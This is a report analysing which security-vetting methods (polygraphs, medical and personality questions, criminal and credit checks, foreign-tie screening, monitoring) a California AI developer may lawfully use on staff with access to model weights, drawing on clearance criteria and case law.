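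The exemptions for defense work let only the federal government give lie detector tests, which limits their use to a developer. The Defense Department's exemption, reproduced in Justia's *29 U.S.C. § 2006* (2024), covers "any employee of any contractor" of the department. That seems to include staff who never work on the defense contract, whereas the FBI's exemption covers only people working under its contracts. A regulation in J. J. Keller's *§801.11 Exemption for national defense and security* (2023) confirms that private contractors may not give the tests themselves. A developer that suspected a spy could ask the department for help, but could not hire its own examiner under this exemption.

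Another exemption covers companies whose primary business is supplying security personnel. They may test applicants who would guard proprietary information, among other things. A company that supplies guards for a developer's data center might qualify, but the developer would not, however many security staff it employs, because its primary business is AI.

A developer can use the exemption for ongoing investigations itself. It may ask an employee to take a polygraph if it meets four conditions:

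1. It is investigating a specific loss or injury to its business, such as theft or industrial espionage.
2. The employee had access to the property concerned.
3. It reasonably suspects that the employee was involved.
4. Before the test, it gives the employee a signed statement that identifies the loss and explains the access and the suspicion.

Google could probably have met these conditions when it discovered Linwei Ding's uploads. A developer that gave annual tests to everyone with access to its model weights would not meet them, because it would have no incident to investigate and access alone is not grounds for suspicion. If weights leaked and 40 engineers could have copied them, the company could test only those it had further reason to suspect. The signed statement also hinders counterintelligence, because it tells a suspect why the company is suspicious.

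Even then, the employer may not dismiss or discipline someone just for failing or refusing the test. It needs additional evidence, which can include the evidence that justified the test, according to the statutory text in J. J. Keller (2022).

California is stricter. *Labor Code section 432.2* (Public.Law) bars private employers from requiring a lie detector "or similar test" as a condition of employment. They may request one only after telling the person in writing of the right to refuse. A California developer that meets all four federal conditions can therefore ask a suspect to take a polygraph but cannot require it.

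Steven McDoniel sued over a polygraph after losing his job at a licensed cannabis farm following a theft there. A California appeals court upheld $100,000 in noneconomic damages but reversed a $212,000 attorney's fee award, according to Ogletree Deakins. Seyfarth's *Prohibited Polygraph Provides Pecuniary Possibility for Plaintiff-Employee* (2025) notes that no California appeals court had previously decided whether violating the polygraph rule could support a wrongful-termination claim.

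### Health and psychology

Government investigators ask clearance applicants about drugs, alcohol and some aspects of mental health. A private employer with 15 or more staff that copied these questions would have to comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The EEOC's *Questions and Answers* divides the ADA's rules into three stages:

- Before a job offer, the employer may not ask about disabilities or require medical examinations, even if they relate to the job.
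- Between a conditional offer and the first day of work, it may ask about any medical matter if it treats all new employees in the same job category alike.
- After that, medical questions and examinations must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

Under the 1995 guidance, an employer may ask an applicant before making an offer when she last used illegal drugs, but not how often she used them or whether she was ever addicted, because past addiction can be a disability. It may also ask whether she drinks, but not how much. Since January 2024, California has generally barred employers from asking about past cannabis use, except for jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance.

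A developer has the most freedom to ask about mental health after making a conditional offer, but it may not be able to act on the answers. Under California's rules on medical examinations, set out in the Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), an employer may withdraw the offer only if the applicant could not do the essential duties, or would endanger someone's health or safety, even with reasonable accommodation.

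Suppose a research engineer discloses that she takes medication for bipolar disorder. The developer might worry that a foreign agent could exploit her illness, or argue that a stolen model could endanger the public. To act on either concern, it would need evidence about her in particular, and a diagnosis is very weak evidence of whether someone will steal.

Once an employee starts work, the developer needs a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition prevents her from doing her job or makes her a direct threat before it can require a medical examination. The EEOC allows periodic medical examinations only for a few public-safety jobs, such as police officer and airline pilot. Guarding a dangerous model differs from flying a plane because a pilot's heart attack can directly cause a crash, whereas medical conditions do not ordinarily lead to espionage. Annual psychological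 examinations for everyone with access to model weights would therefore probably be unlawful.

Employers can also break these rules by using a personality test. *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, concerned three brothers who worked for a furniture and appliance rental chain. Employees seeking promotion had to take nine tests, which included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. One true-or-false statement was "My soul sometimes leaves my body." The company refused to consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the tests.

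Rent-A-Center argued that it was measuring personality and mood, not diagnosing illness, and that no psychologist had interpreted the results. It compared what the depression questions measured to the sadness people feel when their team loses the World Series. The judges doubted that a company would deny someone a promotion for feeling sad on the day of the test. They held that the test was a medical examination because its designers intended it at least partly to reveal mental illness. Someone with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and could lose the promotion, whatever the company's purpose.

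The company never argued that the test was job-related and necessary for its business, so the court did not decide that question. A developer could make that argument to defend testing existing staff, but not applicants who have yet to receive an offer. MTTLR, a law journal, describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over such tests.

The EEOC's guidance does not treat a test that measures only honesty as a medical examination, so such a test would be safer. In California, however, a court might have to decide whether a written honesty test is "similar" to a lie detector. The state also treats a puzzle or game as a medical or psychological examination if it is likely to reveal a disability.

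The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to request genetic information, which includes relatives' medical histories. A developer therefore may not ask whether an applicant's parents had a mental illness or an addiction, even after a conditional offer. (Questions about relatives abroad raise separate problems.)

### Criminal history

California's Fair Chance Act bars employers from asking about convictions before making a conditional offer, which the ADA does not do. The Act covers employers with five or more staff, and its current regulations took effect on October 1, 2023, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California Employers Amended Ban the Box Regulations Effective October 1 2023*. Before a conditional offer, employers may not even search the internet for an applicant's criminal record. They also may not advertise that applicants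 "Must Have Clean Record".

Some records remain off limits after the offer, including arrests that did not lead to conviction, sealed convictions and most juvenile records. A limited exception applies to someone awaiting trial on bail. If police arrested an engineer for copying a former employer's files and prosecutors dropped the case, the developer could not use the arrest. It could probably still ask the former employer what happened and consider the engineer's conduct, because the ban applies to the arrest itself.

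If the developer wants to withdraw an offer because of a conviction, it must follow these steps:

1. It assesses whether the conviction has a "direct and adverse relationship" with the specific duties of the job, considering the offense, the time since it occurred and the nature of the work.
2. It notifies the applicant of its preliminary decision and provides any report or other written material it relied on.
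3. It gives the applicant at least five business days to respond, and at least five more if the applicant disputes the record and is gathering evidence.
4. It considers the response and, if it still rejects the applicant, sends a final notice that explains the right to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department.

For a job with access to model weights, a conviction two years ago for stealing an employer's source code is directly relevant, while a shoplifting conviction from 12 years ago probably is not. Under the regulations, a policy that automatically rejects people for convictions seven or more years old is presumed not to be tailored closely enough to the job.

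An employer that does the research in-house must still complete the second step, because the material it must hand over includes search results and news articles. The procedure also covers existing staff whom an employer re-checks because of a new policy or practice, so a developer that introduced criminal checks for its current engineers would have to treat them as applicants.

Employers may ask about criminal history before an offer if a law requires them to check it. A company's own security policy does not count as such a law. A law requiring the government to investigate someone for a clearance probably does not count either, because the exception does not apply when the law assigns the check to another body.

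New York State's law mainly regulates how employers use convictions. Employers with ten or more staff may reject someone over a conviction if it relates directly to the job, or if hiring the person would pose an unreasonable risk to property or safety. The property ground could help an AI developer reject someone convicted of theft who would work on a neighboring team but could still reach the model weights. New York City has stricter rules on timing, and an employer there must generally finish its other checks and make a conditional offer before it looks at criminal history.

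### Debts and credit reports

Foreign intelligence services may offer money to people in debt, so a developer may want to see a candidate's credit report. California Labor Code section 1024.5 (reproduced by FindLaw) bans private employers from using these reports, with exceptions that include managers, employees who can transfer the employer's money, and employees with access to confidential or proprietary information. That information must derive economic value from being secret, and the company must take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

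An engineer who can copy unreleased weights fits this exception well, but a cafeteria worker with no access to them does not. A recruiter would need access to some other valuable secret to qualify. The more people a developer lets see the weights, the harder it becomes to claim that it takes reasonable steps to protect them, which weakens any argument that all staff qualify because the internal network is open to them.

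The employer must also give the candidate a separate notice identifying the exception it relies on, according to the California Employers Association's *Can Employers Run Credit Reports in California* (2025). Littler's *California Joins States Restricting Use Credit Reports Employment Purposes* suggests that workers may be able to seek civil penalties for violations by suing on the government's behalf under state law.

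Section 1024.5 restricts only credit reports, so a developer can still ask candidates directly about their debts. Federal bankruptcy law forbids a private employer to fire someone solely for having gone bankrupt, but several federal appeals courts have held that this does not protect job applicants.

### Private accounts and politics

California Labor Code section 980 bars employers from asking applicants or employees for their personal social media passwords, making them open their accounts in front of an interviewer, or making them reveal the contents. The law counts email and text messages as social media. A developer therefore cannot ask an applicant for her WeChat messages to find out whom she knows in China, but it can read her public posts.

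The section makes an exception for existing employees. An employer may request personal social media that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of alleged misconduct or lawbreaking, and may use the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. If logs showed that an engineer had sent model files to a private account, the developer could ask to see the relevant messages, but it could not ask every engineer for messages to check for theft.

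Sections 1101 and 1102 bar an employer from adopting a policy that tends to control its employees' political activities or affiliations, and from threatening to dismiss them to influence their politics. The California Supreme Court has interpreted political activity to include campaigning for a cause as well as supporting a party. A developer could not dismiss an engineer for joining protests against building more powerful AI, although it could dismiss her for leaking model weights in support of that cause.

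Membership in a foreign political party is a harder case. In *Black v. Cutter Laboratories* (1955), the California Supreme Court refused to make a drug manufacturer reinstate a Communist Party member, largely because it regarded members as committed to sabotage. A developer could cite that decision to defend rejecting a member of the Chinese Communist Party, but a court might not extend the reasoning to someone who joined as a student to improve her job prospects. Evidence that she takes instructions from party officials would be a much better reason to reject her than her membership alone. Sections 1101 and 1102 contain no general exception for security.

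### Monitoring staff after hiring

Employers can generally monitor their own computers and networks, especially if they have told staff to expect it. That covers the kind of log search that exposed Ding. Opening an employee's personal email with a password captured from a work laptop is riskier, because federal law forbids unauthorized access to stored communications. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, so an investigator who secretly tapes an interview with a suspect may break the law.

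California's constitutional right to privacy applies to private employers, but it permits some targeted surveillance. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home hid a camera in an office to find out who was using a computer there at night to view pornography. The California Supreme Court held that this intruded on the privacy of the two women who worked in the office, but was not offensive enough to make the employer liable. This was partly because the home had a specific reason for the camera and operated it only outside the women's working hours. An AI developer would find it much harder to defend permanent hidden cameras aimed at every researcher's desk.

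The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees' and applicants' data since January 1, 2023. It covers companies with annual revenue above roughly $26 million and some smaller ones that handle large amounts of personal data. A covered developer must tell staff what it collects and why, and staff can ask to see the data, so an engineer under secret investigation could ask what the company has collected. The act makes exceptions for legally privileged material and for defending legal claims or cooperating with the police. These may cover part of an investigation file, but the act has no general exception for counterintelligence.

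Further privacy regulations, in effect since January 1, 2026, require companies to assess the privacy risks of some monitoring, including software that systematically observes staff to infer their reliability or predict their behavior. For monitoring that began before 2026 and continues, the deadline for this assessment is December 31, 2027. From January 1, 2027, a company that lets software make employment decisions, such as dismissals, without meaningful human involvement must also notify the people concerned, explain the decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A developer could avoid the rules on automated decisions if an investigator reviewed each alert, understood how the software had produced it, and had the authority to overrule it.

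Software used in employment decisions can lead to discrimination even when a person reviews its output. Since October 1, 2025, the California Civil Rights Council's regulations have covered software that only "facilitates human decision making" about employment benefits. They forbid using this software to discriminate through a proxy, which they define as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one.

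An insider-risk program might add points for messages in Chinese and late-night logins. Chinese-born engineers would then score higher for using their first language, and perhaps for working after evening calls to relatives in Shanghai. If investigators used the scores to decide who kept access to model weights, those engineers could claim national-origin discrimination. A system that looked for unusually large downloads would be easier to defend and would better match what Ding did. Under the regulations, whether the employer tested the system for bias is relevant to such a claim, and the employer must keep the system's data for at least four years.

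### Rules for a California developer

| Inquiry | Rule | Main exception | Result for a developer guarding model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | No tests for applicants or routine tests for staff | Investigation of a specific loss, with reasonable suspicion | May ask a suspect, but may not insist |
| Mental health | No questions before a conditional offer | Same questions for everyone entering the job category, before work starts | May ask after the offer, but can rarely reject someone over the answer |
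| Personality test | Medical rules apply if the test can reveal a mental disorder | Tests that measure only traits such as honesty | Should avoid clinical tests |
| Relatives' medical history | No requests | None for security | May not ask |
| Criminal record | No inquiry before a conditional offer | A law requires the employer to check | May check after the offer, then must assess the person individually |
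| Credit report | No use for most positions | Access to valuable secrets that the company protects | May use one for staff with access to weights, after giving notice |
| Personal accounts | No requests for passwords or private content | Relevant to an investigation of an employee's alleged misconduct | May read public posts; may request private messages only in such an investigation |
| Politics | No policy that tends to control political activity or affiliation | No general security exception | May act on theft or leaks, but not on lawful campaigning |
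| Network monitoring | Notice to staff and access to their data | Privileged material, legal claims and cooperation with police | May monitor company systems |
| Automated risk scores | No discrimination by proxy; notice and other duties from January 2027 if software decides alone | Meaningful human review avoids the 2027 duties only | Should test for bias and have a person decide |

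## Applying security clearance criteria to AI laboratory staff

A developer needs a standard for judging the answers to the vetting questions it may ask. It can copy parts of the federal government's standard for security clearances. The foreign influence criterion is the hardest to copy, because the ties that worry investigators, such as parents in another country, are much more common among immigrants.

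### The thirteen guidelines

The Security Executive Agent (2017), the official responsible for clearance policy, set out the criteria in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). Each of its thirteen guidelines describes a concern, then lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may outweigh them. Adjudicators consider the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether anyone could use the conduct to pressure them.

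SEAD 4 does not govern a company's own vetting. The table sorts the guidelines by how far a developer in California could adopt them for staff who can copy model weights.

| Guideline | The government's concern | Use by a private developer |
|---|---|---|
| K. Handling protected information | Leaking secrets or storing them in the wrong place | Freely; it already covers proprietary information |
| L. Outside activities | Outside work that conflicts with security duties | Freely, if the developer asks about all outside work |
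| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorized access, downloads or devices | Freely |
| B. Foreign influence | Foreign ties that divide loyalties or expose someone to pressure | Modified: specific ties only, never birthplace |
| C. Foreign preference | Acting in another country's interests | Modified: work for a foreign government, but not a second passport |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, rule-breaking and refusal to cooperate | Modified: lies on an application, but not refusal of a polygraph or medical evaluation |
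| F. Financial considerations | Heavy debts or unexplained wealth | Modified: credit reports only for roles that qualify under state law |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal drug use and misuse of other substances | Modified: recent illegal use, but not past addiction or, generally, past cannabis use |
| J. Criminal conduct | Crimes, including credible allegations that never led to a charge | Modified: relevant convictions, after a conditional offer |
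| A. Allegiance | Disloyalty to the United States | Leave alone, except for acts such as espionage or sabotage |
| D. Sexual behavior | Conduct that is criminal, indiscreet or open to blackmail | Leave alone; treat any conviction under J |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgment | Leave alone, except for intoxication at work |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability | Leave alone |

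Linwei Ding's uploads from Google would have counted against him under both K and M, and neither guideline depends on where someone comes from.

Allegiance is a poor test for a workforce with many noncitizens. An engineer from France on a work visa owes allegiance to France, so a developer that demanded loyalty to the United States would effectively be selecting by citizenship status. Most of the foreign-preference guideline also makes sense only for Americans, because it covers conduct such as failing to use a U.S. passport at the border. Even under that guideline, a second citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. A developer that rejected dual citizens would be stricter than the government and would repeat the mistake that led Clifford Chance and Arnold & Porter to settle.

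A developer should also avoid copying the government's rule for close cases. Under SEAD 4, an agency may grant eligibility only if doing so is clearly consistent with national interests, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". Investigators will have more doubts about people whose relatives and former employers are abroad, because those facts are harder to check. A private employer that resolved every doubt against the candidate would therefore reject immigrants more often, even when it had no evidence against them.

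SEAD 4 lets an agency approve someone on conditions, such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. A developer could do the same if it imposed the same conditions on anyone with a similar tie, whatever their national origin. It could also let candidates answer its concerns before it decides, as the government generally does through its review procedures.

### Foreign ties and national origin

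Under Guideline B of the U.S. security clearance criteria, contact with a relative abroad may disqualify an applicant only if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, pressure or coercion. Adjudicators consider which country the relative lives in and what the relative does there. They also consider whether the contact is casual, whether the applicant has deep ties in the United States, and whether the applicant promptly reported any approach from abroad.

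A private developer's criteria need to be at least as specific as those for a security clearance. Its position is strongest when it vets a candidate's own conduct, such as taking a secret salary from a foreign state. In his testimony, former CIA officer Tom Lyons gives the example of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who received $50,000 a month from a Chinese university while running an American research lab. Lieber was born in Philadelphia, so a check on birthplace would have missed him, but a question about outside income would at least have forced him to disclose the money or lie.

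The same goes for an undisclosed second job, whether the other employer is in Shenzhen or Seattle.

Relatives are harder to assess because a candidate does not choose them. The risk depends on how much power a foreign government has over the relative and how much the relative matters to the candidate. If an engineer pays for their father's care in a state-run nursing home, officials could plausibly pressure the engineer by threatening to move the father. They would have much less leverage through a cousin who runs a bakery in the same city and speaks to the engineer once a year.

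The developer could ask whether any close relative works for a foreign government, its armed forces or a company it controls, or depends on that government for something it could withdraw. This is better than asking for every relative's citizenship, which reveals very little about whether a foreign government could use a relative to pressure the employee.

Birthplace and ancestry do not belong in the assessment. A birthplace is at most a reason to guess that someone has foreign ties, and the developer can ask about those ties directly. To check that it is being fair, the developer can consider whether it would treat an engineer born in Ohio the same way if her father-in-law were in that nursing home.

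A questionnaire that mentions only China may lead people to infer that the company is trying to identify Chinese people. Asking about every foreign government avoids this, and would also cover the alleged Saudi contact in the OpenAI bugging case. A developer may still reasonably worry more about a government with a record of stealing technology, and Guideline B allows adjudicators to consider such a record.

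### *Molerio v. FBI*

The leading case on relatives abroad is *Molerio v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1984). Daniel Molerio, an investigator at the Immigration and Naturalization Service, applied to become an FBI agent in 1979. He already held a secret clearance and ranked fifth of 785 applicants. The FBI put him on its list for the next class, subject to the investigation required for a top secret clearance.

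The investigation turned up "something in New York having to do with his family". Agents interviewed Molerio again about his relatives' politics, including his father's past membership of a Cuban group that had supported Fidel Castro. In November 1980 the FBI rejected him without giving a reason.

Molerio sued, alleging among other things that the FBI had discriminated against him because of his Cuban or Hispanic origin. The FBI admitted that it had considered his relatives in Cuba and that it generally gave special weight to relatives in countries with hostile governments. Judge Antonin Scalia, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that this policy was not evidence of national-origin discrimination, because it would apply to anyone with relatives in such a country.

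Molerio also argued that the policy had a disparate impact, since people of Cuban ancestry are more likely to have relatives in Cuba. Scalia replied that the policy affected Cubans no more than East Germans, Iranians or North Vietnamese. He then relied on Title VII's national security exception, which recognizes clearance requirements. He held that the fact that such requirements disadvantage people with connections to particular countries "is not alone evidence of discrimination".

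A private developer that applies a rule on relatives to everyone could use the first part of this reasoning to argue that it is judging ties, not national origin. The decision does not bind courts in California, but the argument makes sense without reference to the government.

The answer on disparate impact is much less useful to a private company. The FBI's clearance requirement rested on an executive order, but a developer's own vetting policy falls outside the exception, so the developer would have to show that its rule was job-related and necessary. Scalia's comparison with East Germans would not help much, because a court could compare Cuban-born applicants with US-born applicants instead.

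The FBI also invoked the state secrets privilege, which only the government can claim, and showed the judges its reason for not hiring Molerio in a secret affidavit. They concluded that the reason had nothing to do with his father's political rights and upheld the dismissal of the case. Molerio never learned the reason, whereas a developer would normally have to disclose its reasons and its investigators' notes to a plaintiff.

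The government's clearance decisions also receive unusual deference. The EEOC (2026) reaffirmed, in a federal employment case, that it cannot review the substance of a clearance decision or whether a job should require a clearance. A company that rejects someone under its own version of the same criteria is not protected from review in this way.

The case warns investigators that their records may be wrong. An FBI memorandum described Molerio's father as the head of the Socialist Workers Party in the New York area, but the father swore that he had never been associated with the party. The court did not decide who was right.

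### Screening for substantive contacts

Section 126.18 of the ITAR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, allows a foreign company with permission to receive unclassified U.S. military data to share it with regular employees from third countries without further approval. Unless the employees hold a clearance from the host government, the company must have them sign a nondisclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, including China and Iran.

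Substantive contacts include:

- regular travel to the country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a residence there
- a salary or other continuing payment from it
- other acts that indicate a risk of diversion

Nationality alone does not bar access, but the State Department presumes that an employee who has substantive contacts with people from certain countries poses a risk, unless it decides otherwise. The company must keep its screening records for five years.

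The department introduced this method in 2011 because its earlier rules effectively forced foreign companies to collect employees' nationalities and countries of birth. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) explains that this requirement conflicted with privacy, labor and human rights laws abroad. AI developers in the United States now face a similar conflict.

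Section 126.18 covers only transfers inside the country where the foreign company operates, so it does not exempt US developers from the usual rules. A developer in San Francisco can use it only as a model for questions about employees' foreign ties.

Some of its questions suit an American employer better than others. Whether someone has a foreign salary or a second home is a definite fact, and either could apply to anyone. But "contact with nationals" would cover an engineer who calls her mother in Shanghai, and "business relationships with persons from such countries" could cover renting an apartment in Oakland from a landlord who emigrated from China. A developer should replace both with questions about foreign officials, government-controlled organizations, and requests for confidential information.

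The standard also leaves a lot to judgment. The State Department's DDTC, which administers the ITAR, calls it discretionary and offers advice only as a last resort, so two managers could reach different conclusions about the same holiday in Beijing. Writing down examples in advance, such as how many trips count as regular travel, would help a developer avoid judging Chinese-born staff more harshly.

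### Matching the vetting to the job

Most employees at an AI company cannot copy a model's weights, so there is little reason to ask them all about their relatives. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose scaling vetting to the harm that each person's access could cause:

1. Most staff would undergo only a check of their legal status and of government lists of restricted people and organizations.
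2. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about substantive contacts.
3. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The developer would judge the results by criteria adapted from SEAD 4, including foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

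This fits employment law well, because an employer that must show a question is job-related can point to what the job would allow someone to steal.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works on protecting AI systems from the most capable governments, has proposed a more demanding scheme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Its acknowledgments include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, though this does not mean that either company endorses the draft.

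| Sensitivity level | Obligations the draft attaches to it |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A nondisclosure agreement and acknowledgment of monitoring |
| 3 | Also reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also notice of travel and acknowledgment that critical operations need two people's approval |
| 5 | Also special rules for people who look after weights, and restrictions after they leave |

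People at every level complete a "Private SF-86", which is modeled on the government's long questionnaire for clearance applicants but relies on sources a company can lawfully use. Levels 4 and 5 add interviews with the employee and with references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

The draft is legally weakest in giving everyone the full questionnaire. A developer would struggle to explain why a receptionist with no access to research should list her foreign relatives. Khawam and Schnabel's first tier avoids this problem.

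A rule requiring staff to report all foreign contacts would barely affect an American with no relatives abroad, but could require an immigrant to report every family gathering. A narrower rule could cover only contact with foreign officials and with anyone who asks about confidential work. Post-employment restrictions may be unenforceable in California, which voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, although a former employee must still keep trade secrets.

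Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting has inherent limits and list its adequacy as an open question. A private investigator can interview a former manager but cannot check whether the manager's name appears in intelligence files.

### The argument over nationality

Security specialists have good reasons to worry about coercion. Lyons describes pressure on Chinese citizens through their families and through exit bans, which prevent people from leaving the country. An engineer who visits her parents in China could be barred from returning to California unless she cooperates. Lyons also describes state talent programs that offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, and whose recruits often do not know that the sponsor works for the government.

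On this view, an employer that ignores nationality overlooks a real difference between two equally honest engineers, one a Chinese citizen and the other an American. The Chinese citizen may face a demand that nobody could make of the American, and her clean record is no evidence of how she would respond.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to using nationality as a test. Most people whom a government could coerce never face such a demand, and bribery, resentment and ambition can lead people of any nationality to steal. Exposure to coercion also depends partly on where a person's family lives, so a naturalized American with parents in Beijing may be more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Oakland. Lyons also wants Congress to target the Chinese party-state rather than the Chinese people, whom Lyons considers the party-state's first victims.

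Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many established practices in personnel security have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". Employers rarely learn which of the people they rejected would have stolen something, so they cannot easily test their criteria. This is a reason to be cautious about any single factor, such as nationality, debt or relatives abroad.

Replacing nationality restrictions with uniform questions solves only part of the problem, because the questions can still have a disparate impact. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer rejects everyone who has a parent or sibling in a country with a hostile government. Of 200 qualified applicants born in the United States, 196 pass, compared with 30 of 100 born in China. The pass rates are 98 and 30 percent. The second rate is about 31 percent of the first, far below the 80 percent rule of thumb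 for disparate impact.

Suppose the developer instead asks only about relatives over whom a foreign government has specific power, and rejects two of the American-born applicants and 12 of the Chinese-born as a result. The pass rates become 99 and 88 percent, and the ratio rises to 89 percent. The narrower question is easier to defend and is probably a better measure of the risk, but the developer should still consider whether limiting access would work as well as rejecting those 14 people.

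### A base-rate example

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing being tested for is rare. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, five of whom are stealing or preparing to steal its secrets. Its screening test flags 80 percent of real insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and a real test would probably make more errors.

| | Insiders | Innocent staff | Total |
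|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 250 | 254 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 4,745 | 4,746 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

The test flags 254 people, including four of the five insiders, so only 1.6 percent of those flagged are guilty. A developer that dismissed all of them would lose 250 innocent employees and still employ one insider. An investigator who followed the government's rule on doubt might nevertheless recommend against all 254.

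A second check narrows the group. Suppose the developer examines the 254 people's download records, and this check flags three of the four insiders and 2 percent of the 250 innocent people. That leaves three insiders and five innocent people, few enough to interview. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors. If both flag late-night work, for example, many more innocent people will fail twice.

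Nationality performs worse than the first test. Suppose 1,000 of the employees were born in China, and three of the five insiders are among them. Only 0.3 percent of the Chinese-born employees are then insiders, although that is six times the rate among other employees. Dismissing all 1,000 would be illegal, and it would remove a fifth of the workforce while leaving two insiders in place.

The example helps explain how security specialists and their critics can argue without addressing each other's claims. The specialists may be right that the risk is several times higher in one group, even if the critics are also right that an employer can learn almost nothing about a particular person from their membership of it.

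### Five candidates

Suppose a developer in San Francisco is hiring five people for a team that can copy the unreleased weights of a general-purpose model. It makes each of them a conditional offer, then asks all five about other jobs, payments from abroad, large foreign investments, relatives over whom a foreign government has specific power, and attempts to obtain confidential information. No license requirement applies to the weights.

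| Candidate | Status under export controls | Protection from citizenship-status discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. citizen born in China | U.S. person | Yes |
| Iranian citizen with a green card | U.S. person | Yes, unless he missed the deadlines for naturalization |
| Russian citizen with asylum | U.S. person | Yes |
| Indian citizen on an H-1B visa | Foreign person | No |
| Canadian citizen born in China, on a work visa | Foreign person | No |

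Suppose a citizen born in China discloses that her brother manages a state-owned chipmaker and that she sends him money. The developer may ask how close they are, why he needs the money and whether he has asked about her work. It should ask the same questions of a colleague from Ohio whose brother-in-law has that job. If her answers raise no specific concern, she should get the job and the same access as the rest of the team. If they do, the developer could require a second person's approval whenever she copies model weights. It would be better to require this of everyone, which protects against all insiders and singles out nobody. Rejecting her because of her brother would be risky, since she could argue that the approval requirement would have been enough.

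**The Iranian permanent resident** visits his parents in Tehran every year. Neither export controls nor his citizenship gives the developer a sound legal reason to reject him or keep him off the team. The developer can require all staff to report travel to high-risk countries and to leave their work laptops at home on those trips. These rules also help with export compliance, because carrying controlled files into Iran is an ordinary export even if the traveler is a U.S. person.

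Suppose he later reports that an airport official asked what he does at work. Under Guideline B, such an approach is a concern, but reporting it promptly counts in the employee's favor. The developer could briefly suspend his ability to copy weights while it investigates, as it would for an American approached in the same way. Punishing him for the report would teach other employees not to report such approaches.

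**The Russian asylee** has the same access rights under export controls as a citizen, so the developer cannot cite those controls to exclude her, as SpaceX allegedly did with asylees. Her history makes her less likely to help the Russian government voluntarily, but officials might still threaten relatives she left behind. The developer should ask her only the standard questions about those relatives.

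The developer should not ask a candidate from Russia why she received asylum, because the answer could reveal her religion, politics or sexual orientation. An investigator should not call her former employer in Moscow without first discussing it with her, since the call could reveal her location to the authorities and endanger her family. Tax records or former colleagues outside Russia could confirm her work history, and the developer should accept similar evidence from any candidate.

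Suppose a job applicant from India holds an H-1B visa and owns half of a software consultancy in Bengaluru. Section 1981 and California's rules on immigration status probably protect him from rejection over his visa. The developer may ask what the consultancy does and who its clients are, and may require him to sell his share if the consultancy competes with the developer, just as it would require an American to sell a similar company in Texas.

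The employee can work with the weights from his first day. If the job also involves technology that requires a license for India, the developer will need to ask about his citizenships and foreign permanent residency, but his answers should not affect the security assessment.

**The Canadian citizen born in China** emigrated as a child and gave up Chinese citizenship when he became Canadian. He has a strong claim of national-origin discrimination if the developer denies him access to the weights but gives it to a Canadian colleague born in Toronto. The developer should also ask them both the same security questions.

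If the team starts testing whether the model can produce military technical data, his former Chinese citizenship becomes relevant because it still counts under the ITAR. The developer can keep him out of those tests while leaving him on the rest of the project. It should ask both men which citizenships they have held, not where they were born. A third Canadian, born in Beijing to Canadian diplomats and never a Chinese citizen, would count only as Canadian under the ITAR.

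## Vetting required or carried out by the government

Courts largely refuse to review federal decisions about who may see classified information, but they do review private employers' decisions, so a developer that copies the government's clearance criteria does not get the legal protection the government has. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told federal agencies to offer AI companies help with security, which may include vetting the companies' staff. This has made the boundary between government and private decisions less clear.

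### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

Thomas Egan began work in November 1981 as a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. The base had no nonsensitive jobs, so the Navy dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal.

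In 1988 the Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board could not decide whether the Navy should have granted the clearance. Justice Blackmun wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. An official deciding on a clearance predicts whether someone might compromise secrets, and may refuse for reasons unrelated to the person's conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country. The Court thought that an outside body lacked the expertise to review that prediction. The board could still check whether the Navy had in fact denied the clearance and whether it could have moved Egan to a nonsensitive job.

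Lawyers disagree about how far *Egan* goes. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, although executive officials now cite it for broad presidential powers. Congress can provide for review of clearance decisions on their merits, according to a source that Goldberg cites in the *Yale Law Journal*.

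### Discrimination claims about clearances

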